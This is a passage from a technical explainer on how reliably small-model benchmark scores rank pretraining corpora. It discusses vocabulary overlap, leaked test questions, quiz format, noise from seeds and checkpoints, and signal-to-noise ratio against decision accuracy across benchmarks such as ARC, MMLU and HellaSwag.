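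This evidence is weaker than it looks. With three corpora, a measure with no predictive value would rank them correctly by chance on one test in six. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA also share much of their vocabulary, so they hardly count as separate confirmations. FineWeb-Edu's pages may also explain things better than C4's, as well as using different words.

Kim and colleagues therefore tried changing the vocabulary within one corpus. They pooled the words of seven tests, including ARC, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, and ranked every document by how much removing it would bring the corpus closer to that vocabulary. They kept the best-matching 20% of documents and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens, with three seeds. On FineWeb-Edu, average accuracy on the seven tests rose from 59.1% with randomly chosen documents to 61.9% with the selected ones. On four other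 tests, including LAMBADA, it rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is less than the 1.1-point standard deviation across the random-selection runs.

Matching the vocabulary raises scores, mainly on the tests whose words the researchers selected for. The average gain of 2.7 points over seven tests is well short of the 11-point gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4, but that gap is on ARC-Easy alone. UCE did not rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

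The two corpora from the early-training competition fit the same pattern. Cloze MMLU separated them, but HellaSwag did not. TII trained the web-only model on a random part of FineWeb. The other model's corpus was 50% FineWeb-Edu, 21.6% code from The Stack, 18.9% mathematical web pages from InfiMM, and 9.5% text from the general corpus TxT360.

HellaSwag scored zero for separating the two corpora, but the organisers replaced any negative average difference with zero. The two models could therefore have tied, or the web model could have had a small lead, as the C4 and FineWeb-Edu results would suggest. The comparison also can't show which of the four ingredients helped on MMLU, since all of them changed together.

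### Small changes to a corpus

Developers today rarely have to choose between C4 and DCLM. They are more likely to be deciding whether to keep the top 10% or 20% of pages, or how much of a second source to add, and these choices change scores much less than switching from C4 to DCLM does.

*Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, a working note from Ai2, compares 1B models trained on approximately Dolma 1.7 with others trained on approximately DCLM. At 100 tokens per parameter, the ratio DataDecide uses, the average over nine of its ten tests was 51.2% for Dolma and 52.2% for DCLM. The gap was larger on cloze MMLU, where Dolma scored 30.3% and DCLM 33.2%, a difference of about 400 questions.

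The note's author was disappointed that, at 40 tokens per parameter, DCLM improved the nine-test average by only 3% in relative terms, whereas the DCLM paper reported about 15% on its own set of tests. Part of the explanation is that raw accuracy includes points from guessing, while the DCLM suite rescales each test so that guessing scores zero. On cloze MMLU at the same stage, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, a relative gain of 8%. Rescaled to remove the 25 points from guessing, the scores are 4.8% and 7.9%, a relative gain of more than 60%. Rescaling doesn't separate the models any better, so a larger percentage gain doesn't by itself make a test more sensitive.

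DataDecide also includes mixtures of these two corpora with 25%, 50% and 75% DCLM-Baseline. If scores changed linearly with the proportion, each step would change cloze MMLU by about 0.7 points and the nine-test average by about 0.25 points, though real mixtures may not behave so evenly. Magnusson and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 2 points between seeds for some corpora, so with a single run per mixture, the scores could easily come out in the wrong order.

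When Kim and colleagues applied their vocabulary filter to FineWeb-Edu, dropping the worst-matching fifth of documents raised the seven-test average by 2.0 points. Cutting further, from 80% to 20% of the documents, added only 0.8 points in total, or less than 0.3 for each of the three cuts. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 0.4 points for the averages they reported on this corpus. At this model size, the tests can therefore detect the effect of removing the worst-matching documents, but mostly not the difference between two nearby thresholds.

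### Gaps that come from leaked questions

If a test question and its answer are in the training text, a model can do well by remembering them. Kim and colleagues checked for this by searching a sample of up to one million documents from each corpus for any 13 consecutive words that also appear in a test.

| Share of questions with a match | C4 | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.37% | 0.64% | 1.39% |
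| ARC-Easy | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.29% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| LAMBADA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On ARC-Easy, 0.06% is one or two questions, too few to explain a gap of 270. MMLU is less clear. The share of questions with matches is about one percentage point higher in FineWeb-Edu than in C4. If a model answered these extra questions correctly from memory and would otherwise have guessed, it would gain 0.01 × 0.75, or about 0.8 points, which is about a third of the 2.5-point gap between the two corpora. The true effect could be larger, because the search covered only a million documents, a small part of the 26 billion tokens, and would have missed reworded questions. It could also be smaller, since a matching run of words may come from a common quotation and need not include the answer.

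Deleting the suspect documents and training again is a stronger check. Kim and colleagues did this with DCLM, where their vocabulary filter had raised the seven-test average by 4.1 points. After they removed every flagged document, repeated the selection and retrained, 3.4 points of the gain remained.

A prompt can also contain the answer. TII found the answer word for word in 82% of the questions in SciQ, the school-science test. SciQ scores therefore depend partly on copying, and a gap between corpora on this test may have little to do with how much science the models learned.

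### Gaps that come from the quiz format

Nezhurina and colleagues find the largest gap with Nemotron-CC-HQ. After one trillion tokens of training, its model scores 50% on MMLU in letter format, against 24% for DCLM and 26% for FineWeb-Edu. Much of the corpus is web pages that a language model has rewritten, some of them into text resembling instructions and answers. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that this material teaches models to handle multiple-choice questions, unlike the other two corpora.

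The rest of their results support that reading. Nemotron leads DCLM by 4 points on ARC-Easy, 7 on ARC-Challenge and 2 on HellaSwag, and trails it by 8 on LAMBADA. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu models score 19% and 20%, about what guessing would give, while Nemotron's scores 62%. Averaged over all eleven tests, Nemotron leads DCLM by about 8.5 points. MMLU and CommonsenseQA account for about three quarters of that lead, and without them it falls to 2.7 points.

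Nemotron may well be the better corpus, but reading the 26-point MMLU gap as a gap in knowledge would greatly overestimate how much better. Learning the format is also useful if the finished model has to answer multiple-choice questions, though this advantage may not last. DCLM-1B, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on four trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM, reaches 47% on MMLU. Longer training may have taught it to answer with letters, or the maths and code in its training mixture may have helped.

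DataDecide has a pair of corpora that would isolate this effect, Dolma 1.7 with and without Flan. Flan consists of instruction-style exercises with answers, so it is the part of Dolma most likely to teach the quiz format. Magnusson and colleagues don't report the pair separately, and their cloze scores would not show most of the effect anyway. Heineman and colleagues found that the DataDecide models, among others, scored at chance in letter format. Dolma therefore probably contained too little Flan to teach the skill within 100 billion tokens, unlike Nemotron-CC-HQ, which has a much larger share of instruction-like text.

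## How much do scores vary when the corpus stays the same?

Even when the corpus stays the same, a model's score can vary with the questions in the test, the random starting values of its weights, the order in which it reads the text, and the checkpoint at which training stops. A short formula gives the effect of the choice of questions. Measuring the effects of starting weights and text order takes extra training runs, while measuring the effect of the checkpoint takes only extra tests of saved copies of the model.

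### A limited number of questions

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written. If a model would answer a share *p* of all such questions correctly, its score on *N* of them has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N).

About two thirds of possible question sets would give a score within one standard error of *p*, and 95% would give a score within 1.96 standard errors. If a model gets 48% of OpenBookQA's 500 questions right, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. The table applies the formula to scores typical of one-billion-parameter models, with the multiple-choice tests in cloze format.

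| Benchmark | Questions | Typical score | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a gap, if the models' errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 33% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 65% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 55% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 68% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 38% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 48% | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The last column is too pessimistic for comparing corpora, because both models answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference between the two models' scores on each question instead. The same questions tend to be easy or hard for both models, and subtracting one score from the other cancels out that shared difficulty.

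Suppose models A and B both take OpenBookQA. A gets 250 questions right and B gets 240, so A leads by 2 points. Both are right on 190 questions and both are wrong on 200. Those 390 questions say nothing about which model is better. The lead comes entirely from the other 110, of which A alone gets 60 and B alone gets 50. With *b* and *c* for these two numbers,

SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = √(110 − 0.2) / 500 = 0.021.

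The standard error is 2.1 points instead of 3.2, with no extra computing, but the 2-point lead is still smaller than one standard error.

The same result follows from the two separate standard errors and the correlation *r* between the models' right and wrong answers:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

In the example, *r* is 0.56. When *r* is 0.5 and the two models score about the same, the gap between their scores has the same standard error as a single score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to several models at once, which is necessary for comparing many corpora. It also accounts for questions that come in groups. For example, some of MMLU's history questions share a passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The test therefore provides less independent evidence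 than the same number of unrelated questions would.

Retraining a model on identical text changes many of its answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs with the same corpus and model size but different seeds. Agreement between the runs' answers on ARC-Easy and SciQ settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the models choose each of four options about equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs pick the same option on 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the questions and different options on the rest. Their total scores are usually close despite this. The models had at most 410 million parameters, and larger ones may agree more often.

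### Why retraining moves a score less than new questions would

The error from the choice of questions matters most when a team wants to know which model has learned more science in general. If the team only wants to know which corpus gives the higher score on ARC-Challenge, the 1,172 questions are fixed, so the only noise comes from training and is usually smaller.

Suppose that, whatever the seed, models trained on some corpus always get 300 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions right and 572 wrong, and get each of the other 300 right half the time. The average score is 450 out of 1,172, or 38.4%. Only the last 300 questions add variation between runs, and if their results are independent, the standard deviation is √(300 × 0.25) = 8.7 questions, or 0.74 percentage points. The binomial formula gives 1.4 points for the same score because it also includes the variation from which questions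 were chosen for the test.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of this kind for language models of the current type. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the initial weights. They tested each model at 21 points during training and averaged the standard deviation of scores across the ten models over those points. They published the question error as the half-width of a 95% interval. The table shows that figure divided by 1.96, which puts both kinds of error on the same scale.

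| Benchmark | Mean final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, letter format | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and cloze MMLU, changing the seed moves the score about half as much as a new set of questions would. A team that uses only the binomial formula will therefore dismiss some gaps that would reappear after retraining. Madaan and colleagues also note that the variation across seeds is smaller, and closer to what is needed to compare data mixtures.

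Letter-format MMLU is the exception. Its scores differ between seeds by more than the formula predicts, even though the models score at chance. This is probably because a model guessing at letters often favours one of them, and the favoured letter can change with the seed. Thousands of answers then change together, whereas the simple model above assumes that each question varies independently. The letter format therefore adds noise as well as hiding what the models know, and the researchers advise teams to use cloze format when comparing pretraining choices. They also found that the two formats rank finished models similarly, with a correlation of 0.92 over 70 models.

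Shortening a benchmark to save compute increases the variation between seeds. In the same study, a published method that keeps only 100 carefully chosen questions per benchmark raised the standard deviation between seeds from 0.21 to 2.06 points on HellaSwag and from 0.80 to 1.80 on ARC-Challenge. Removing questions that don't separate strong models from weak ones improved precision only modestly and shifted the average score.

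### Twenty extra models at one billion parameters

Madaan and colleagues used models of seven billion parameters, larger than those most teams use to compare corpora, and did not vary the data order. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models of one billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of a single Ai2 data mixture, varying the initial weights in ten runs and the data order in the other ten. They tested 3,200 checkpoints from these runs, which took 23,000 GPU hours in total.

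They calculated noise in four ways for each benchmark:

- **Initial weights:** average each run's last checkpoints, then take the standard deviation across the ten runs with different weights.
- **Data order:** do the same for the ten runs with different orders.
- **Whole training run:** add up the changes in score from one checkpoint to the next, ignoring their direction, subtract the overall improvement, and divide by the number of steps. If the scores are 30, 32, 31 and 34, the changes add up to 6 points and the improvement is 4, so the result is (6 − 4) / 3 = 0.67 points.
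- **Final checkpoints:** take the standard deviation of the last checkpoints of one run.

The final-checkpoint measure needs no extra training, so it would be a convenient substitute for the others. Across benchmarks, it predicted the noise from initial weights with an R² of 0.82, the noise from data order with 0.86, and the variation over the whole run with 0.95, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints therefore also tend to vary more when a team retrains.

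This result shows that the four measures rank the benchmarks from least to most noisy in much the same order. It doesn't show that the amounts of noise are equal, so a deviation of half a point between checkpoints doesn't imply half a point between seeds. Some of the correlation probably arises because a test with few questions is noisy under any of the measures. Averaging the last checkpoints of a run doesn't remove the noise from its seed, since the runs still differed after the team did this.

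### The checkpoint at which training stops

Most comparisons use only the final checkpoint, but scores still fluctuate between checkpoints at the end of training. Heineman and colleagues saw ARC-Challenge accuracy vary within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints at one billion parameters. If corpus A's run happened to stop at a high point and corpus B's at a low one, A could lead by more than a point for that reason alone.

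They also give the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, as a share of the score. OLMo 2 1B is an Ai2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on four trillion tokens. The last column converts the standard deviation to points, using the typical scores from earlier.

| Benchmark | Deviation as a share of the score | Points at a typical score |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3 |
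| MMLU | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.3% | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1% | 0.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 3.0% | 1.4 |

The 0.8-point standard deviation on ARC-Challenge and the 1.7-point range probably come from different models, because thirty independent scores with that standard deviation would usually span more than 3 points. Either way, checkpoint noise on ARC-Challenge is roughly as large as many of the gaps between similar corpora.

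Scores are least noisy on the two largest tests and noisiest on the smallest, as the binomial formula would suggest. But the number of questions isn't the only factor. The researchers also tested their models on AutoBencher, a set of some 30,000 questions written by a language model, and its scores were noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint than those on a random 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

Five checkpoints can be too few to estimate this noise reliably. For a 7-billion-parameter model, samples of five checkpoints gave a standard deviation within 20% of the value from all 30 in 39% of cases on HellaSwag and 44% on ARC-Challenge. Samples of 20 did so in 97% and 98% of cases.

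On MMLU, by contrast, noise estimates from five or ten checkpoints never came within 20% of the value from all 30, and estimates from 20 checkpoints did so only 54% of the time. A single outlier among the 30 would produce this pattern, because samples that miss it underestimate the noise and samples that include it overestimate the noise. The looser test supports this explanation. Estimates from five checkpoints came within 100% of the full value 83% of the time, which is also how often a random five of the 30 would miss any particular checkpoint. If this explanation is right, MMLU scores were normally stable in this model, but a team that stopped training at the outlier would have recorded a very misleading score.

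### Does fixing the seed help?

In one small experiment, fixing either the initial weights or the data order removed little of the variation in loss between runs. Loss is the training objective and measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models of 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of noise were independent and additive, the expected standard deviation with both varying would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105.

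So either source alone produced nearly all the variation. The usual explanation is that training amplifies small differences, so any change at the start is enough to make runs diverge, and a second change adds little more variation. An estimate from five runs is typically off by about a third, so these runs don't rule out 0.0105, but they make it unlikely that fixing the data order would make a comparison much less noisy.

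Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same for benchmark accuracy at one billion parameters. When Allen-Zhu repeated an experiment on seed noise with the data order fixed and only the initial weights changing, accuracy still varied substantially.

Sharing a seed between two models can make comparisons less noisy in some experiments. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from training on an artificial bracket-matching language before ordinary text. Without this extra training, the average over its main tests was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds. With it, the scores rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the same seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points for the gains and about 0.25 for the baseline scores, which suggests that sharing a seed cancelled some of the random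 variation. With only three pairs, the difference could also be chance.

A comparison of pretraining datasets can't fully copy this design. Two models can start from the same initial weights, but they can't read the same documents in the same order, because each trains on a different dataset. And if changing the data order alone produces nearly the full variation, giving both models the same seed will cancel little of it.

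When a team trains on only part of a large corpus, scores also depend on which documents are sampled. Kim and colleagues kept the selected text fixed across seeds in their vocabulary-filtering experiments, so the spread they report, at most 0.66 points on a seven-test average, does not include this variation. Their filter beat both alternatives with every seed. The FineWeb team drew a new sample for each seed, which is closer to what would happen if another team repeated the comparison from scratch.

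### How large is the noise at one billion parameters?

The most direct evidence for models of this size and training length comes from Allen-Zhu and from Magnusson and colleagues. Allen-Zhu trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ, and 1 to 3 on the other multiple-choice tests, including both parts of ARC. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. Scores varied by up to 9 points on tests in which the model must write out its answer. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations between seeds of up to 2 points for some corpora.

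Both sets of figures are less alarming than they sound. Allen-Zhu's swings are differences between runs, not standard deviations. If each swing is the gap between the best and worst of the eight runs, it averages about 2.8 standard deviations when scores are normally distributed. A 4-point swing then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and swings of 1 to 3 points correspond to standard deviations between 0.4 and 1.1.

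The 2-point figure from DataDecide is the highest of many rough estimates. A standard deviation calculated from three runs can easily be half or twice the true value. If all 25 corpora had a true standard deviation of exactly 1 point on some test, the largest of the 25 estimates would still be about 1.9 on average. The two studies are therefore consistent with typical noise of around one point on the smaller tests, though individual corpora could be noisier.

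Allen-Zhu's training recipe may also have made the scores vary more. Each step used about 197,000 tokens, a seventh of what DataDecide used for its largest models, and individual documents have more influence on each update when steps are smaller. Nobody has tested how much this affects benchmark scores for models of this size.

A standard deviation of one point makes many comparisons unreliable. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 1.4 points, so two runs on the *same* corpus would differ by more than a point nearly half the time. HellaSwag scores probably vary much less. If their standard deviation at one billion parameters is close to the 0.21 points that Madaan and colleagues measured at seven billion, the difference between two runs on the same corpus will have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, and a one-point gap will almost never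 arise by chance. That would help explain why C4's small lead on HellaSwag was so repeatable.

A team can still recognise a real difference despite noise of this size. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web pages, trained five 400-million-parameter models on its own corpus and five on a rival called UltraX. On a combined score of many tests, which runs from 0 to 1, the ReScraper models averaged 0.154 and the UltraX models 0.142. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.004, and the worst ReScraper run beat the best UltraX run. To save money, the study measured seed noise only at this smallest size, so it is unclear whether its larger models are equally steady.

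### Why one study calls training stable and another calls it noisy

Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and describe language modelling as "largely stable". This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu, who considers 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens too noisy to settle most questions about model design.

The two studies need different degrees of precision. Van der Wal and colleagues wanted to know whether training follows the same course whatever the seed. They looked at whether accuracy starts to rise at the same stage, whether larger models beat smaller ones, and whether the models' internal representations develop alike. Their largest model is nearly thirty times the size of their smallest, and on the tests these models can do at all, seed noise of about a point rarely hides the effect of that much extra size. Allen-Zhu was comparing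 designs of the same size whose scores differ by perhaps two points, and there the same amount of noise can reverse the result.

Noise of one point won't hide the gap between C4 and FineWeb-Edu on ARC-Easy, but it can easily reverse the order of two neighbouring mixtures.

Van der Wal and colleagues found mostly stable scores, but two of their runs, both at 410 million parameters, scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on the four tests where all the models beat chance. In both runs, the training loss had spiked and accuracy had dropped sharply. Statistics of the models' weights showed that these runs were abnormal long before their scores fell, but the researchers could reliably predict the final scores only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

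Two failures in ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate at that size, and a different training recipe might produce none. Still, a failed run would distort a comparison far more than ordinary seed noise, because a team with one run per corpus would see only a bad score and blame the data. The team could check the loss curve, which had spikes in both failed runs and in none of the other 48.

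## Which of the benchmarks rank corpora reliably?

To compare benchmarks, Heineman and colleagues proposed the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how large the differences between corpora are relative to the noise. They checked it against decision accuracy, which measures how often a small experiment picks the same corpus as a larger one.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Take a group of models trained with about the same amount of compute. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest score, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's average. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides one by the other:

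SNR = [(highest score − lowest score) / mean score] ÷ [standard deviation over the final checkpoints / mean score].

Suppose 25 models, each trained on a different corpus, score between 34% and 42% on a test and average 38%. The signal is the range divided by the average, 8 / 38 = 0.21. If a model's score varies by 0.8 points (one standard deviation) over its last checkpoints, the noise is 0.8 / 38 = 0.021, and the SNR is 10. Because the signal and the noise are divided by nearly the same average, the SNR is roughly the number of standard deviations between the best corpus and the worst.

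Even a useless benchmark would have an SNR of about 4 across 25 models. If 25 scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest and lowest will be about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average. This gap grows with the number of models, so SNRs from groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

### Decision accuracy

Write s_A for corpus A's score in the small experiment and t_A for its score in the target experiment. Then

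decision accuracy = (number of pairs where s_A − s_B and t_A − t_B have the same sign) / (number of pairs).

Twenty-five corpora form 300 pairs. If the small experiment ranks the same corpus higher as the target does in 197 of them, decision accuracy is 65.7%. Random guessing would get about 150 pairs right, or 50%.

Kendall's tau, an older measure of agreement between rankings, equals twice the decision accuracy minus one. It is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (197 − 103) / 300 = 0.31.

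The 300 pairs aren't independent, because each corpus appears in 24 of them. If a benchmark ranked the 25 corpora at random, its decision accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 7 points around 50%. About one random ranking in 40 would score above 64%.

### Six benchmarks compared

Heineman and colleagues calculated both measures for the DataDecide models, scoring each test by accuracy. The SNR column is for one-billion-parameter models after 100 billion tokens of training. The decision accuracy column shows how well 150-million-parameter models, which need about 2% of the compute, predict the ranking at one billion.

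| Benchmark | SNR at 1B | Decision accuracy, 150M to 1B | Pairs right, of 300 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0% | 279 | 0.86 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% | 223 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% | 267 | 0.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3% | 250 | 0.67 |
| OpenBookQA | 2.1 | 65.7% | 197 | 0.31 |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 47.7% | 143 | −0.05 |

ARC-Easy comes first because corpora differ widely on it. Multiplying its SNR by the checkpoint noise of OLMo 2 1B, about 0.9 points, gives a gap of about 19 points between the best and worst corpora. The estimate is rough because the noise comes from a different model, but Kim and colleagues found a gap of 11 points among only three corpora.

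MMLU does well because its scores have little noise. The same calculation gives only about 3 points between its best and worst corpora, but its 14,042 questions keep the checkpoint noise near 0.3 points. Magnusson and colleagues found the same contrast between MMLU and ARC-Easy at 150 million parameters, where MMLU scores varied little between seeds and ARC-Easy scores varied widely between corpora.

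Lower noise also makes a result depend less on which checkpoint a team uses. When Heineman and colleagues used 300-million-parameter models to predict the 1B ranking, MMLU and CommonsenseQA had nearly the same signal (0.054 and 0.056), but the noise was 0.004 on MMLU and 0.01 on CommonsenseQA. They then recalculated decision accuracy 10,000 times with random picks from the last five checkpoints, and it varied less on MMLU than on CommonsenseQA.

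ARC-Challenge probably has a wider spread than MMLU, at about 5 points, but its checkpoint noise is also larger, at about 0.8 points.

OpenBookQA's weakness is noise, not a lack of signal. Heineman and colleagues report the two separately at a larger scale, for models of about 1.5 billion parameters and four trillion training tokens. OpenBookQA's signal was 0.145, slightly above MMLU's 0.139, but its noise was three times MMLU's. The models came from different developers, so the signal includes differences in design as well as in training data.

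Ranking by BoolQ score put the right corpus first in fewer than half the pairs, as a random ranking often would. The models also failed to beat a trivial baseline on BoolQ, which fits this result.

OpenBookQA and BoolQ have SNRs below the 4 or so that noise alone should produce. Twenty-five models with that much independent noise would be very unlikely to score so close together, so the noise estimates for these two tests are probably too high, possibly because scores were still drifting over the last five checkpoints. OpenBookQA's decision accuracy is just outside the range of most random rankings, so the test probably carries a little information about corpora.

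### Why HellaSwag ranks corpora less well than MMLU

HellaSwag ranks 44 more pairs of corpora incorrectly than MMLU does, even though its signal-to-noise ratio is higher. Its noise is very low, about 0.3 points, and the estimated gap between its best and worst corpora is about 4 points. Based on these figures, it should rank corpora about as well as MMLU.

However, the two columns describe models of different sizes. HellaSwag's SNR comes from models of one billion parameters, while its decision accuracy also depends on models of 150 million. Magnusson and colleagues found that HellaSwag predicts the final ranking poorly until the small experiment passes a certain amount of compute, and then its accuracy rises steadily. ARC-Easy gave useful predictions with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models.

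A simple calculation shows how many errors noise alone should cause. Suppose the corpora's true averages and the noise both follow normal distributions, and two experiments rank the same corpora with equal noise. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, then

decision accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

For HellaSwag, the best and worst of the 25 scores are 11.8 noise standard deviations apart. The extremes of 25 normal values are usually 3.9 standard deviations apart, so the scores have a standard deviation 11.8 / 3.9 = 3.0 times that of the noise, and a variance 9 times as large. Noise therefore accounts for 1/9 of the variance in scores and the corpora for the other 8/9, which gives ρ = 8/9 and an expected decision accuracy of 85%. The same calculation gives 82% for MMLU.

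The observed figures are 74% for HellaSwag and 89% for MMLU. The calculation is only a rough guide, since its figure for MMLU is too low, but noise at one billion parameters cannot easily explain why HellaSwag falls 11 points short. Either the 150-million-parameter models' HellaSwag scores are much noisier or closer together, or the order of the corpora really changes as models grow.

Noise between checkpoints explains little of the shortfall in decision accuracy. Heineman and colleagues also predicted the 1B ranking from 60-million-parameter models, first using single checkpoints and then averaging the last five at both sizes. Averaging raised HellaSwag's decision accuracy only from 71.1% to 72.3% and left MMLU's at about 89%. The remaining errors must come from differences that persist across checkpoints, such as the effect of the seed or a real change in ranking between the two sizes.

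For a team that trains its candidates at one billion parameters, HellaSwag is probably a better test than you would expect from its 74%, because that figure mostly measures how well 150-million-parameter models substitute for larger ones.

### Does a high SNR mean a reliable ranking?

Heineman and colleagues found a correlation of R = 0.791 between signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and decision accuracy across the ten benchmarks in the suite that DataDecide uses, for models of 60 to 750 million parameters. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. The correlation corresponds to an R² of 0.63, but a table in their appendix gives 0.57 for the same definition of SNR, and they don't explain the difference. With so few benchmarks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

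The researchers also tried 22 ways of measuring the spread of scores and kept the one that correlated best with decision accuracy. Selecting it this way makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. Their measure uses only the best and worst corpora, but the relative standard deviation, which uses all 25 scores, gave almost the same R² (0.566), so the correlation doesn't depend on that choice.

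The extremes can still mislead about a particular benchmark. Suppose 24 corpora are equally good and the 25th is far better. The signal is large, and the benchmark reliably ranks the 24 pairs that include the outlier. It ranks the other 276 pairs at chance, so it gets about 24 + 138 = 162 of the 300 pairs right, or 54%, despite its high SNR.

Some tests have a high SNR but rank corpora poorly. TriviaQA, which has the model write answers to trivia questions, has the highest SNR of the knowledge tests, at 27.9, but a decision accuracy of only 68.3%. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, has an SNR of 23.8 and a decision accuracy of 59.7%. In the appendix figures for 1B models, SNR and decision accuracy correlate at about 0.73 over the ten tests in DataDecide's suite, but at only about 0.42 over all 19 knowledge tests.

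SNR is more useful for ruling tests out. All seven knowledge tests with an SNR below 5 ranked fewer than three quarters of the pairs correctly.

### Would more or better questions help?

Heineman and colleagues drew random samples of questions from six benchmarks and recalculated SNR and decision accuracy at each sample size. Adding questions helped up to about 1,000, after which some benchmarks gained little. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a longer version would probably rank corpora better. But a sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has 14 times as many questions.

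The researchers sorted MMLU's 57 subjects by SNR and found that the best 16 alone had a higher SNR than the full test. Using only these subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, or about 8 pairs in 300. They did not report testing this selection on a separate set of corpora, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low SNR may also indicate bad questions. Another study found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest SNR. We would expect about seven by chance, so this is only weak evidence.

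### How well does one run at one billion parameters reproduce the ranking?

A team that trains one model per corpus at one billion parameters needs to know how often repeating the experiment would give the same ranking. The table above doesn't show this, since its predictions come from smaller models. The 1B ranking used to check those predictions also appears to rest on a single run per corpus, because the study lists 225 models for 25 corpora and nine sizes. If so, even a perfect small experiment would order some pairs wrongly, since chance in the 1B runs would decide the order of nearly tied corpora.

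Magnusson and colleagues used a better target, the average of three seeds at one billion parameters. They plotted decision accuracy for each benchmark over a range of compute, including the 1B runs themselves. ARC and MMLU matched the target ranking with much less compute than HellaSwag. HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande were uninformative until compute passed a threshold. BoolQ was better than chance only for checkpoints from the 1B runs.

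The results for those runs are too favourable, though, because each run is also one of the three in the target average. Even if corpora made no difference to the scores, one run's final score would correlate at 1/√3 = 0.58 with an average that includes it, and the formula above would give a decision accuracy of about 70% instead of 50%. BoolQ's late improvement could come entirely from this overlap.

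The overlap also matters on a moderately informative benchmark. If corpora and seeds contributed equally to the variation in scores, a single run would rank about 80% of corpus pairs the same way as a three-run average that included it. A new run would agree with that average on about 71% of pairs, and two single runs would agree with each other on only 67%. A fairer test would use one seed to predict the average of the other two, which is possible because DataDecide has three runs per corpus.

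### What is known about LAMBADA

Neither DataDecide's ten tests nor Heineman and colleagues' thirty include LAMBADA, so it has no comparable SNR or decision accuracy. The most useful substitute is *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, which trained ordinary baseline models on four corpora and tested them on LAMBADA and three of the other benchmarks.

The four corpora are C4; SmolLM3, which mixes heavily filtered web pages with 15% code and maths; OLMo3, which includes many academic papers; and Marin, which is mostly filtered web text from DCLM. The table gives scores in percent for one-billion-parameter models trained on 21 billion tokens, with one run per corpus. Each score is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. The last column comes from three baseline runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on Marin.

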